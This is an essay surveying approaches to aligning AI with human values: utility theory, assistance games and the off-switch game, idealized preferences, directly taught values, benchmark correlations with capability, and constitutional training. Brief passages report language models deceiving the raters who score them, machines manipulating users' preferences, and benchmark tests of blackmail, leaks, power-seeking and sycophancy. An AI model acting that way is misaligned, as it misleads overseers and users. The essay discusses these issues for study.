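A machine that maximises something needs numbers, and under the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences among gambles can provide them if they meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles, though some philosophers doubt that people always can. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If all four hold, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

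The numbers come from choices between gambles and certain outcomes. Suppose a woman would most like a holiday in Japan, then one in Wales, and would least like to stay at home. Let Japan have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. She chooses between Wales for certain and a gamble between Japan and home, and the odds are varied until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she reaches that point at a 70% chance of Japan, Wales has a utility of 0.7. This number predicts other choices. An 80% chance of Wales, with home otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so she should prefer a 60% chance of Japan, with home otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.6.

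The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can lose money by acting on them. The encyclopedia's example is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. She brings A to a dealer and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less.

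Both this argument and the theorem are about consistency. The theorem doesn't imply that Wales would do the woman 70% as much good as Japan, or that she chooses a place because of its utility. The utility function summarises preferences she already has. Both a saint and a man who consistently seeks out pain can satisfy all the theorem's conditions. A central complaint of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A preferentist therefore needs a separate reason for satisfying people's preferences, such as respect for their judgment.

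The zero point is arbitrary here, as it is for a reward model's scores, and so is the size of the unit. This doesn't matter for one person, but it does when adding two people's utilities, because doubling all of her husband's numbers would double his weight in the total without changing his preferences. In the exchange with Gardels, Russell suggests that a simple AI which maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect the plurality of human values. It would, but only after somebody had chosen a common scale, which the theorem doesn't supply. Russell lists comparing different people's preferences among the open problems.

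### A machine that is unsure what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned Russell's approach into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective, but only the person knows that objective. Earlier methods inferred an objective from someone's behaviour, and the robot could then adopt it as its own. A robot that watched people get coffee in the morning might end up trying to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot's fixed goal is for the person to have the coffee.

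Here is a small version. A travel assistant works for a man who cares mainly about saving money or mainly about saving time, and it begins by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. It then sees him take a slow, cheap coach to his sister's house when he could have taken a fast train. Suppose that a man who cares about money would take the coach 90% of the time, and one who cares about time would take it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

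P(money | coach) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The assistant must now book him a flight that he can't change. The right flight (cheap and slow if he cares about money, direct and expensive if he cares about time) is worth 10 to him, and the wrong one is worth −20. Booking the cheap flight has an expected value of 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 20, or about 4.5. The assistant should ask him first, because asking guarantees the right flight and is worth 9 after subtracting 1 for the interruption.

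The assistant should eventually stop asking. If q is the probability that the man cares about money, booking the cheap flight is worth 30q − 20, which exceeds the value of asking, 9, only when q is above about 97%. A second coach trip, treated as independent evidence, would raise q to 95%, and asking would still be better. A third would raise it to 99%, and the assistant should then book the flight. It asks because a mistake would be serious and the man has information it lacks, not because anyone programmed it to be polite.

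The 90% and the 20% have to come from a model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify the most common one, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how reliably people pick what they prefer. With two options, this is again the Bradley-Terry formula, with β multiplying the difference between the scores. If β is zero, the man chooses at random and the assistant's estimate stays at 50% after his coach trip, whereas a very large β makes that one trip almost conclusive. The accuracy of the assistant's conclusions therefore depends on how well the model describes his choices.

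People may also behave differently because they know that a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person who can make two items of office supplies, after which a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are then worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she favours them and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She does best to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. So even an ideally rational person with no false beliefs may choose the option she likes less in order to influence what the machine learns. A system that treated each of her choices as a plain ranking of the options would get her preferences wrong.

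The same researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an uncertain machine never does worse by letting a person veto its plan, provided that the person vetoes only plans that would make things worse. This is a strong condition, and their own counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

In RLHF, a language model can raise its score by fooling the people whose judgments produced it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing from deceiving people, because its success depends on what the person really wants and not on the feedback. Assistance games are difficult to put into practice, because acting well under uncertainty about the objective takes a great deal of computation, and the designers need a model that predicts how a person will respond to the machine. The paper's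 algorithm, which separates predicting from acting, produced much more effective assistants than a standard reinforcement-learning method did. But the guarantee against deception holds only inside the game, where the designers have already specified how the person's behaviour relates to the true objective.

### Why did he take the coach?

The travel assistant considered only money and time. Perhaps the man hates coaches, could easily afford the train, and took the coach because he had promised to travel with an elderly neighbour. The economist Amartya Sen called this kind of motive "commitment", where someone knowingly chooses an option that is worse for him than another available to him. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), he complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do and his actual choices.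 "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen thought a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration, a view discussed in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012).

In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) agrees that preferences are not rankings of expected benefit to oneself. He replies that preferring one option to another means ranking it higher in light of everything one considers relevant, including moral commitments. On this account, the man did prefer the coach, because keeping his promise mattered more to him than his comfort.

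This reply keeps preference close to choice by weakening its connection to welfare, and according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone can keep both connections strong. This is a serious problem for economists who measure welfare by people's choices. It matters less for Russell, whose machine is supposed to realise people's preferences, selfish or not. But the machine would still need to find out about the promise. If it had recorded only that the traveller ranks coaches above trains, it would book him a coach next month, when he is travelling alone.

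Hausman's main objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A man may take the coach because he wrongly believes that the trains are on strike. Hausman's example is Romeo, who finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead, and kills himself. An observer who went by his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet, but he killed himself because he thought he could no longer have that life. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A chess player hopes for some replies from her opponent more than others, although she doesn't choose the reply.

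I think this objection refutes Samuelson's definition but not Russell's view, because Samuelson equates preferences with choices, while Russell treats choices only as evidence of preferences. Russell agrees that people's actions often fail to reflect what they want. Someone who loses at chess has usually made a mistake, and a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that he had wanted to lose. A machine therefore has to model how people think, including what they believe and where they go wrong. But it must then infer preferences, beliefs and errors from the same behaviour, and there is a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate them.

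### Cruel and adapted preferences

A machine that overcomes these problems might correctly learn that its owner wants to hurt people. The 2017 post *the value alignment problems problem*, on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, argues that a machine aligned with values would have to know when to refuse. It would need some understanding of rights and obligations, and its task would no longer be simply to do what the user wants.

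Russell answers that the machine serves everyone, so the victim's preferences count too. Adding them up often gives the right result. If a bully would gain 5 from tormenting someone who would lose 20, the total falls by 15 and the machine should refuse to help. But if there are five such bullies, their gains total 25, which exceeds the victim's loss, so the machine should help them. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites on this problem, avoided that result by excluding malicious preferences from the sum. Most people would agree with him, but excluding them is a moral judgment about which preferences deserve to count, and we could not derive that judgment from any amount of data about what the bullies prefer.

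Russell seems to make a judgment of the same kind. In the exchange with Gardels, he says that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious belief that requires killing them, "every time". Adding up preferences wouldn't guarantee that result. Russell could fairly respond that his judgment is a very modest piece of moral theory, which people with different religions and politics already accept, and that machines can avoid catastrophe without settling the hard dilemmas. That seems right, but designers would still have to do a little moral theorising.

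Adapted preferences are harder, because they may harm the person who holds them. A girl who grows up where women don't go to university may sincerely say that she doesn't want to go, and a machine that satisfies her preference helps keep her from going. Russell acknowledges the problem, noting that culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences to suit the powerful, and that a machine might learn to do the same to make its users easier to please. It is also unclear whether a machine in 2022 should satisfy the preferences a person has in 2022, those she will have in 2035, or some average of the two.

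We can't solve this by discarding every preference that other people have influenced. As Russell points out, newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, so adults must have acquired theirs somewhere. The girl's brother, who does want to go to university, got that wish from his surroundings too. To call her preference suspect but not his, we need some idea of which influences are acceptable, or of what she would want without the bad ones.

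### The retreat to idealized preferences

Asking people what they want can help when their choices are misleading. The man can explain that he dislikes coaches, and people can state preferences about things they will never get to choose. But asking doesn't remove false beliefs. Romeo, if asked in the tomb, would have said he wanted to die. The girl would say she doesn't want to study. As the AI Safety Book notes, people also can't usefully judge an AI's work once the tasks become too complex for them.

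Preferentists therefore appeal to idealized preferences, which are what people *would* want if they were calm, well informed and reasoning properly. This works well for Romeo, who would have waited for Juliet to wake up had he known she was alive. It may also work for the girl, if being well informed includes knowing how other women live. But Hume's worry that a well-informed person could still be cruel applies to the bully.

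Idealized preferences are closer to values than clicks are, because a person's values help determine what she prefers on reflection. When she deliberates about whether to keep a promise, for example, she thinks about what she owes people. But many idealized preferences aren't values. A man may go on preferring coffee to tea after any amount of reflection, without thinking that coffee is good or right. An idealized preference is also only a ranking, so a complete list of what someone would choose on reflection would contain many of the verdicts that her values lead to, but not her reasons for them. The verdicts might be enough for a machine that only has to act, but not for one that has to explain itself or persuade her that she has made a mistake.

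A deeper worry is that there may be no complete list of preferences to find. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the attempt, popular among behavioural economists and endorsed by Hausman, to recover people's true preferences by removing the errors from their choices. It objects that this attempt pictures a perfectly rational agent inside each fallible human being. Suppose a man takes cake when the cake is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what both taste like and how both will affect his waistline. He may have made no mistake in reasoning either time and simply have no settled preference between them. If so, any "true" preference that a machine reports for him is invented.

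Nobody observes idealized preferences, even where they exist, so they lack much of what made preferences attractive. Someone's choice can show that an ordinary prediction about it was wrong. But if a machine predicts that a man would prefer the train on reflection and he takes the coach, it can treat his choice as an error and keep its prediction. Designers would have to decide what counts as an error and how calm a person must be for their preference to count, which is the kind of judgment that Russell wanted to spare them. And a machine that overrides what a woman says in favour of what a wiser version of her would have said is no longer deferring to her judgment in any sense she would recognise.

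The retreat doesn't have to go that far. A machine can idealize a person's preferences in small steps that people can check. It can tell the man that the trains are running and see whether he still wants the coach, or tell the girl about a scholarship and give her a month to think about it. After each step, the actual person makes a new choice that others can observe. This fits assistance games well, since the machine already has reason to ask, and it seems to me the most defensible form of the view. However, the machine then needs to learn from reasons as well as rankings. If it asks the man why he took the coach, he will probably say that he had promised his neighbour.

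## The view that values should be taught directly

A machine can use the traveller's promise to his neighbour only if it knows what a promise is and why people keep promises. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks argued, in separate work with Mantas Mazeika and with Thomas Woodside, that developers should teach models such things directly instead of expecting models to learn them from records of what people choose.

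Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that language models were learning users' preferences about summaries, answers to questions and computer code, and that people often called these task preferences "human values". Some values do get into such data, since a contractor may mark an answer down for being cruel. But the quality of a summary usually depends on whether the writer understood the article.

People also prefer smarter models. Suppose a contractor compares two answers to a question about tax and picks the correct one. The reward model learns to score sound reasoning about tax more highly, and the language model learns to produce it. The developer meant to teach the model values but made it better at tax. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality, a gain in general ability as a side effect of work meant to make a model safer. They don't think ability is bad in itself. A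 more capable model avoids some accidents, but it can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. A model, like a person, can be quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report how every safety method affects both safety and general capabilities. Suppose one method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 60 to 70 and leaves its mathematics score at 50, while another raises honesty to 70 and mathematics to 65. Customers would choose the second model, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would choose the first method because it clearly makes the model safer, whereas the extra mathematical ability from the second could help or harm. Their questionnaire for researchers lists "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" as general capabilities, so much of what RLHF does would count as improving capabilities.

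Woodside and Hendrycks add that preferences are often inconsistent, poorly thought out and tied to the situation in which people express them, so they may not apply in the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would create. A contractor's ranking of two draft emails is little help in deciding whether an AI that manages a family's affairs should be allowed to read the daughter's diary.

A preferentist can accept most of this critique. Russell's preferences are over whole futures, so they would cover the diary as well as the emails. The critique is therefore much stronger against RLHF as companies practise it than against the theory that preferences can represent values. But companies have been describing that practice as alignment with human values, and nobody has a dataset of preferences over whole futures.

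### Goods, duties and a parliament

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that models learn intrinsic goods, which are things worth having for their own sake. Their examples are pleasure, autonomy, the exercise of reason, knowledge, friendship and love. They also want models to represent other normative factors, meaning considerations that count for or against an action. These include constraints, such as a rule against lying, and special obligations, such as a parent's responsibility for a child.

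A travel assistant that had learned these factors could recognise that the man took the coach because friendship and the promise outweighed comfort and time. When he travels alone next month, the promise will no longer apply and the train will be the better choice. The assistant might also suggest taking the neighbour by train, since Hendrycks and Mazeika want models to work out how a change of plan would raise or lower each good. They also want the model's estimates of these goods to withstand another system that tries to exploit them. This is hard to achieve because a learned score for friendship can contain mistakes, just as a learned score for summaries can.

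Woodside and Hendrycks expected this kind of training to have less of a side effect on general capabilities, because knowing that promises matter doesn't help much with writing code. They also noted that rival ethical theories share many of these factors and differ mainly in how they combine them. That difference is large, though, and a list of factors doesn't settle what to do when the factors conflict.

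For such cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest an automated moral parliament, adapting an idea from the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord. Different parts of the system represent different ethical views, and the parliament combines their verdicts. For example, a daughter has sold her forgetful father's car because he can no longer drive safely, and she asks an AI to help her persuade him that it is at the garage. In a parliament of 100 delegates, 45 care only about wellbeing and support the lie because it will spare him distress. Another 35 forbid lying, and the other 20 think a daughter owes her father the truth. The lie fails by 55 votes to 45, and the AI offers to help her break the news gently.

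If the designers had moved ten seats from the delegates who forbid lying to those who care only about wellbeing, the parliament would have approved the lie by 55 to 45. The parliament makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to allot the seats. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest including the ethical beliefs of several groups of stakeholders and letting an uncertain delegate ask people for help. They also expect a system with many delegates to be harder to game than one with a single score. Those are advantages over a reward model that averages everyone's clicks. But the designers must either allot seats by polling people, which again aggregates human judgments, or choose the weights themselves.

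### Do smarter models score higher on tests of values?

Two years later Hendrycks and Mazeika joined Ren and colleagues in measuring how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability, including mathematics problems and exam questions, and combined the results into one score per model. The score is the weighted sum of the test results that varies most from model to model, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

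ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in ability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a preference test, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

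Ren and colleagues set up every benchmark so that safer models score higher, and correlated the scores with the amount of computation used to train each model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with an AI judge whose criteria aim to match people's preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between replies from two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
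| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. So MT-Bench, a standard measure of alignment with human preferences, correlates with ability about as strongly as the ability tests do.

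These figures are good evidence that more capable models do better on preference tests, but weak evidence for the 2022 critique's claim that training on preferences makes models more capable. To measure that capabilities externality, researchers would have to test the same model's ability before and after preference training, because a correlation across different models doesn't isolate the effect of training.

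The figures do support the claim that work aimed at these benchmarks may be redundant, because scores would rise anyway as companies built larger models. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models (models without chat training) beat many chat models on MT-Bench. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher preference score as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

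Scores on ETHICS follow a model's ability more closely than scores on either preference benchmark do. This is awkward for Hendrycks, who published the dataset with others in 2021 as part of the effort to teach models about values. Ren and colleagues cautiously explain the result by distinguishing moral knowledge from propensities, or how a model tends to behave. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, and larger models are better at this, as they are at most kinds of recognition. The other two benchmarks test conduct, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers should measure how closely each new benchmark follows ability instead of trusting its label.

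*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of this work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with ability, and recommends that researchers focus on problems that scale doesn't solve. By that standard, researchers should spend their time getting models to avoid cruelty rather than teaching them to recognise it, though the 2022 proposal included both.

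### Later measurements

How closely calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on how calibration is scored. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration directly, its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%. When they used the Brier score, a common alternative that also rewards correct answers, the correlation was 95.5%. This supports earlier advice from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty and recommended that safety researchers leave accuracy to others.

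Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same sensitivity in newer models. In one of their benchmarks, models judge whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. Across 20 models, scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, when dangerous and harmless records had equal weight. The correlation was 0.16 when the scoring counted only the harmless records that a model correctly recognised. With that same scoring, it had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. A change that large is a reason to be careful with any correlation based on a couple of dozen models, including the 2024 correlations.

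These benchmarks measure agent safety rather than preferences or ethics, so they test Ren and colleagues' method more than their main result. Among 21 models, though, those that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), which fits the pattern for conduct.

Evidence about moral reasoning is more mixed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and found that larger models came closer to human judgments. Extra reasoning before the answer also helped, especially in smaller models. But *MoReBench* (2025), which grades the steps of a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion, found little connection between these grades and general ability. Among leading reasoning models, MoReBench scores had correlations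 between −0.12 and 0.43 with scores on Chatbot Arena and on difficult tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

There are two reasons to doubt that *MoReBench* overturns the result for ETHICS. First, it compared only leading models, while Ren and colleagues' models ranged from very small to fairly large, and correlations usually shrink when everyone in the sample is good. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill much better in a school than in a professional league. Second, the grading criteria may have been too specific. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reworded them in more general terms, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with smaller models nearly catching up with the leaders. Many answers had apparently contained the right considerations, but not in the form the original criteria required.

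Larger models seem to be better at predicting what people would judge right. It is less clear whether they are also better at moral reasoning, because moral reasoning scores depend so much on how the grader words the criteria.

### What researchers mean by "values"

The 2022 critique also claimed that researchers were calling task preferences "human values". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* by reading 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Only 9% based values on principles.

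They began with four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. But all four starting papers are about training models on human preferences, including the work by Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and simulated robots and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Papers that cite this work are likely to rely on preferences too, so the 82% figure describes one large and influential branch of research, not the whole field.

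The 79% suffers less from this problem, since a paper on preference training could easily have included a definition of values. However, the annotators often disagreed about whether a paper had one. They gave the same answer 75% of the time, which sounds respectable until one allows for chance. If two people each answer "no" to 80% of the papers at random, they will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement rises above chance as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

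κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

Smart and colleagues report the same value for this question. Agreement was better on whether a paper treats values as preferences or principles, at 85.5% with a kappa of 0.47. Annotators agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper describes values thinly or thickly, so the finding that 66% of papers were "thin" deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement on the 15 questions they list averages about 70%. They also acknowledge that the questions were subtle and hard to reduce to two or three answers.

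Leaving values undefined is sometimes deliberate. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Collin Burns and others openly set the problem aside. Burns and others assume that developers can align an AI researcher with superhuman abilities well enough to prevent a catastrophe without first settling what human values are. That may be a reasonable division of labour, provided nobody later describes the resulting system as aligned with human values.

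Ouyang and colleagues were more careful than many who cited them, noting that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group and not to human values in general. Their caveat is mainly about whose preferences they used, and a developer could address it by recruiting contractors from every country. Hendrycks's objection would remain, because those contractors would still only be giving their opinions about summaries.

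### Stating the principles

If choices are a poor source of values, developers could write down what they want. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as reducing a distance:

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

Here θ is the model's parameters, ω is the target, and f and g translate both into a comparable form. Alignment is "empirical" if the target is observed human behaviour, as in RLHF, and "prescriptive" if the target comes from principles that people choose in advance.

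Rodemann and colleagues object to empirical alignment largely because of sampling problems. The people who rate answers may differ from the people who will use the system, and raters leave some questions unanswered for reasons related to the answers they would have given. People also change in response to AI, so a model's earlier replies may influence the ratings that train its successor. Most of these errors remain however much data a company collects. The researchers also think that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them.

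Rodemann and colleagues use transitivity as their main example. Most people accept it as a principle, yet in experiments they often violate it when there are many options. A system that copied their choices would copy these violations too. The researchers therefore recommend a method that builds the principle into the questions. Once someone has said that they prefer the coach to the train and the train to the plane, the system infers without asking that they prefer the coach to the plane.

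This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking may be wrong. Perhaps the man would have chosen the plane over the coach, and his mistake was to put the coach above the train. Because the system skips the third question, it can't detect the error. Like the other conditions for a utility function, transitivity has no moral content. The statistical argument is a good reason to distrust raw choices, but it doesn't supply the principles that should replace them.

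Rodemann and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit. It compared two methods of generating text from the same language model. One method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the other scored higher on a measure based on stated criteria (coherence with the prompt and little repetition). Human evaluators agreed with the second measure, judging the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time. This shows that following a sensible rule can please people more than copying them does. But the experiment used people's preferences to decide which measure was right.

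Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose that AI should be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These four requirements are a minimum that no local preference can override. Beyond that minimum, AI can adapt to different cultures, for example in how much its career advice takes family into account. The paper's evidence that majorities can't set the minimum includes an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment.

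Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so the AI may not trade them for better results. If exaggerating a drug's benefits would get more patients to take it, an AI trained only on health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the counterpart of flattery, which deceives patients to win their approval rather than to improve their health, and they rule out both. The AI may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but it may not make things up.

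Critics say that such a floor is merely Western. Kazeev and Phan admit that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy can be judged by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. The reply is most convincing for accuracy. Competence depends on which results people want, and Kazeev and Phan accept that when people disagree, the choice is a value judgment.

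The floor also leaves out much of morality. A landlord's letter meant to frighten an elderly tenant could be accurate, honest, legal and effective. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for lawful but harmful requests, and those limits must come from something other than the floor. A floor without kindness or fairness also seems unable to explain why AI shouldn't endorse caste segregation, one of their own examples.

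### How written principles enter training

Kazeev and Phan call constitutional methods an early step in the right direction. The best-known documents of this kind are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. Such a document affects a model only after developers use it in training, which they can do in several ways.

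In the original version of Constitutional AI, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model receives pairs of answers along with a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers train a reward model on these picks and use it for reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF.

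Under ordinary RLHF, the novelist's click teaches the reward model to score praise more highly. If a judging model instead chooses between the replies using the principle "be honest, even when the truth is unwelcome", it should pick the one that points out that nothing happens in the novel. The same formula turns picks into scores in both cases, but a different reply wins, and anyone can read the principle behind the choice.

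Developers can also put a rule into the reward by having a program or another model check each answer and raise or lower its score. Rodemann and colleagues write that rule-based rewards can reduce the human feedback that RLHF needs, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train its R1 model to reason. Rules work best when compliance is easy to check, as it is for the answer to a sum, and a rule like "be honest" is much harder to check.

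Publishing a principle doesn't prove that a model follows it, though customers may assume that it does. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI was aligned with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

### Human judgments by another route

The most serious objection to teaching values directly is that it may itself be a form of preference learning. The ETHICS dataset contains everyday scenarios labeled by human annotators. A model trained on it learns to predict the annotators' labels, so, like any classifier, it fits the mathematics of preference learning. If comparisons of summaries only record what contractors like, ETHICS may only record what annotators disapprove of.

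Written principles seem to have the same weakness. The instruction "be honest" doesn't define honesty, so a model has to interpret it using what it learned from text by people who flatter one another, argue about white lies, and expect different things from a doctor than from a friend. Human judgments therefore determine what a principle means in practice, no matter who writes it.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tested a method that uses no human labels. A model labels moral scenarios itself and looks for a set of labels that fit together. On the ETHICS benchmark, this beat every alternative except training on the human labels. This is some evidence that models have a good deal of moral understanding before anyone labels a scenario for them, and that the labels add to it. But models acquired that understanding from human writing, and ETHICS counts even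 the unsupervised method's answers as correct only when they match the human annotators' labels.

The best reply is that human judgment is the source, but not all human judgments are evidence of the same thing. As with the radiologist's scans, what a network learns depends on what the people who labeled its data were asked. The novelist picks the praise when a company asks which reply she prefers, but she may well say no if it asks whether the praise was honest. Her second answer draws on a value that she ignored in her first, so a developer who wants an honest model should collect answers to the second question.

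The reply assumes that the annotator answers the question carefully, but people can label scenarios as thoughtlessly as they click. An annotator who marks an action "wrong" also doesn't record whether it was wrong because it hurt someone or because it broke a promise, so a model could learn the right verdicts on familiar cases and misjudge new ones. Written principles help because they give at least part of the reason.

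They need interpretation, but so do laws. Judges who decide whether a driver took "reasonable care" learned the word "reasonable" from other people, yet few people would conclude that the law of negligence merely records what judges like. This is partly because lawyers can quote the standard, argue that a judge misapplied it, and appeal. Kazeev and Phan want something similar for AI, with published versions of the floor, reasons for each part, and a way for affected communities to challenge them. Critics have much less to argue with when all they have is a contractor's click.

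This advantage of stating principles depends on people checking how models apply them. In most training of this kind, another model grades the answers, and there are far more of them than anyone could read. If that model was trained on the preferences of people who enjoyed flattery, it may rate warm encouragement as honest, and the novelist will still get her praise.

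## The view that values are the reasons behind preferences

A grader that rates warm encouragement as honest uses the right word but misses why people ask for honesty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training on preferences loses such reasons from the start. They treat a person's preferences as evidence of the values behind them, but don't think an AI should aim to satisfy those preferences. The paper covers topics from decision theory to politics, and it aims to review the problem and suggest research, not to prove any one claim decisively.

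### The same choice for different reasons

Suppose two contractors, Anna and Ben, compare the replies to the novelist, and both pick the one that points out that nothing happens in her chapter. Anna picks it because it is honest. Ben picks it because he believes criticism toughens writers. The dataset contains two identical records. Then another writer sends in an excellent chapter. One reply praises it, and the other invents some faults. Anna picks the praise and Ben picks the invented faults. Someone could have predicted this disagreement from their reasons for the first choice, but not from the records alone.

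In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin concepts, such as "better", and thick ones, such as "honest". Someone who calls a reply honest usually praises it, but also claims that it matches what the speaker believes. This descriptive claim is what helps in new cases. Anna can check whether a reply about a medical scan is honest even if she has never compared two such replies, but she can't do the same for "better" because the word doesn't describe anything she could check.

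A preferentist could answer that more comparisons would have told Anna and Ben apart, as the excellent chapter did, but somebody had to think of that test. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the possible comparisons are endless, so a developer has to choose which to ask about. To find out whether someone has integrity, a developer might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise when it becomes hard to keep, but only a person who already understands integrity would know to ask those questions.

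Values also depend on one another in ways that a ranking leaves out. A woman may care about her health because she wants to be there for her children. An assistant given only her ranking of exercise above television might schedule training every evening, leaving her little time with her children.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many thick concepts take work to apply, unlike simple features of an answer such as its length. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires knowing what the field had already established.

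### Choices that no single number can describe

Sometimes people's reasons don't produce a ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. After long thought, she doesn't prefer either option to the other.

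A small change to the options shows that she isn't indifferent between A and B. Suppose A+ is staying with a slightly better-paid job. She prefers A+ to A, since it is the same life with more money. If she were indifferent between A and B, the extra money would make her prefer A+ to B, but it doesn't. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. A common explanation is that freedom and security are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures both.

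No utility function can represent her preferences. That is, there is no way to give each option a number so that she prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher.

1. She prefers neither A nor B, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A).
3. It follows that u(A+) > u(B), so she must prefer A+ to B. But she doesn't.

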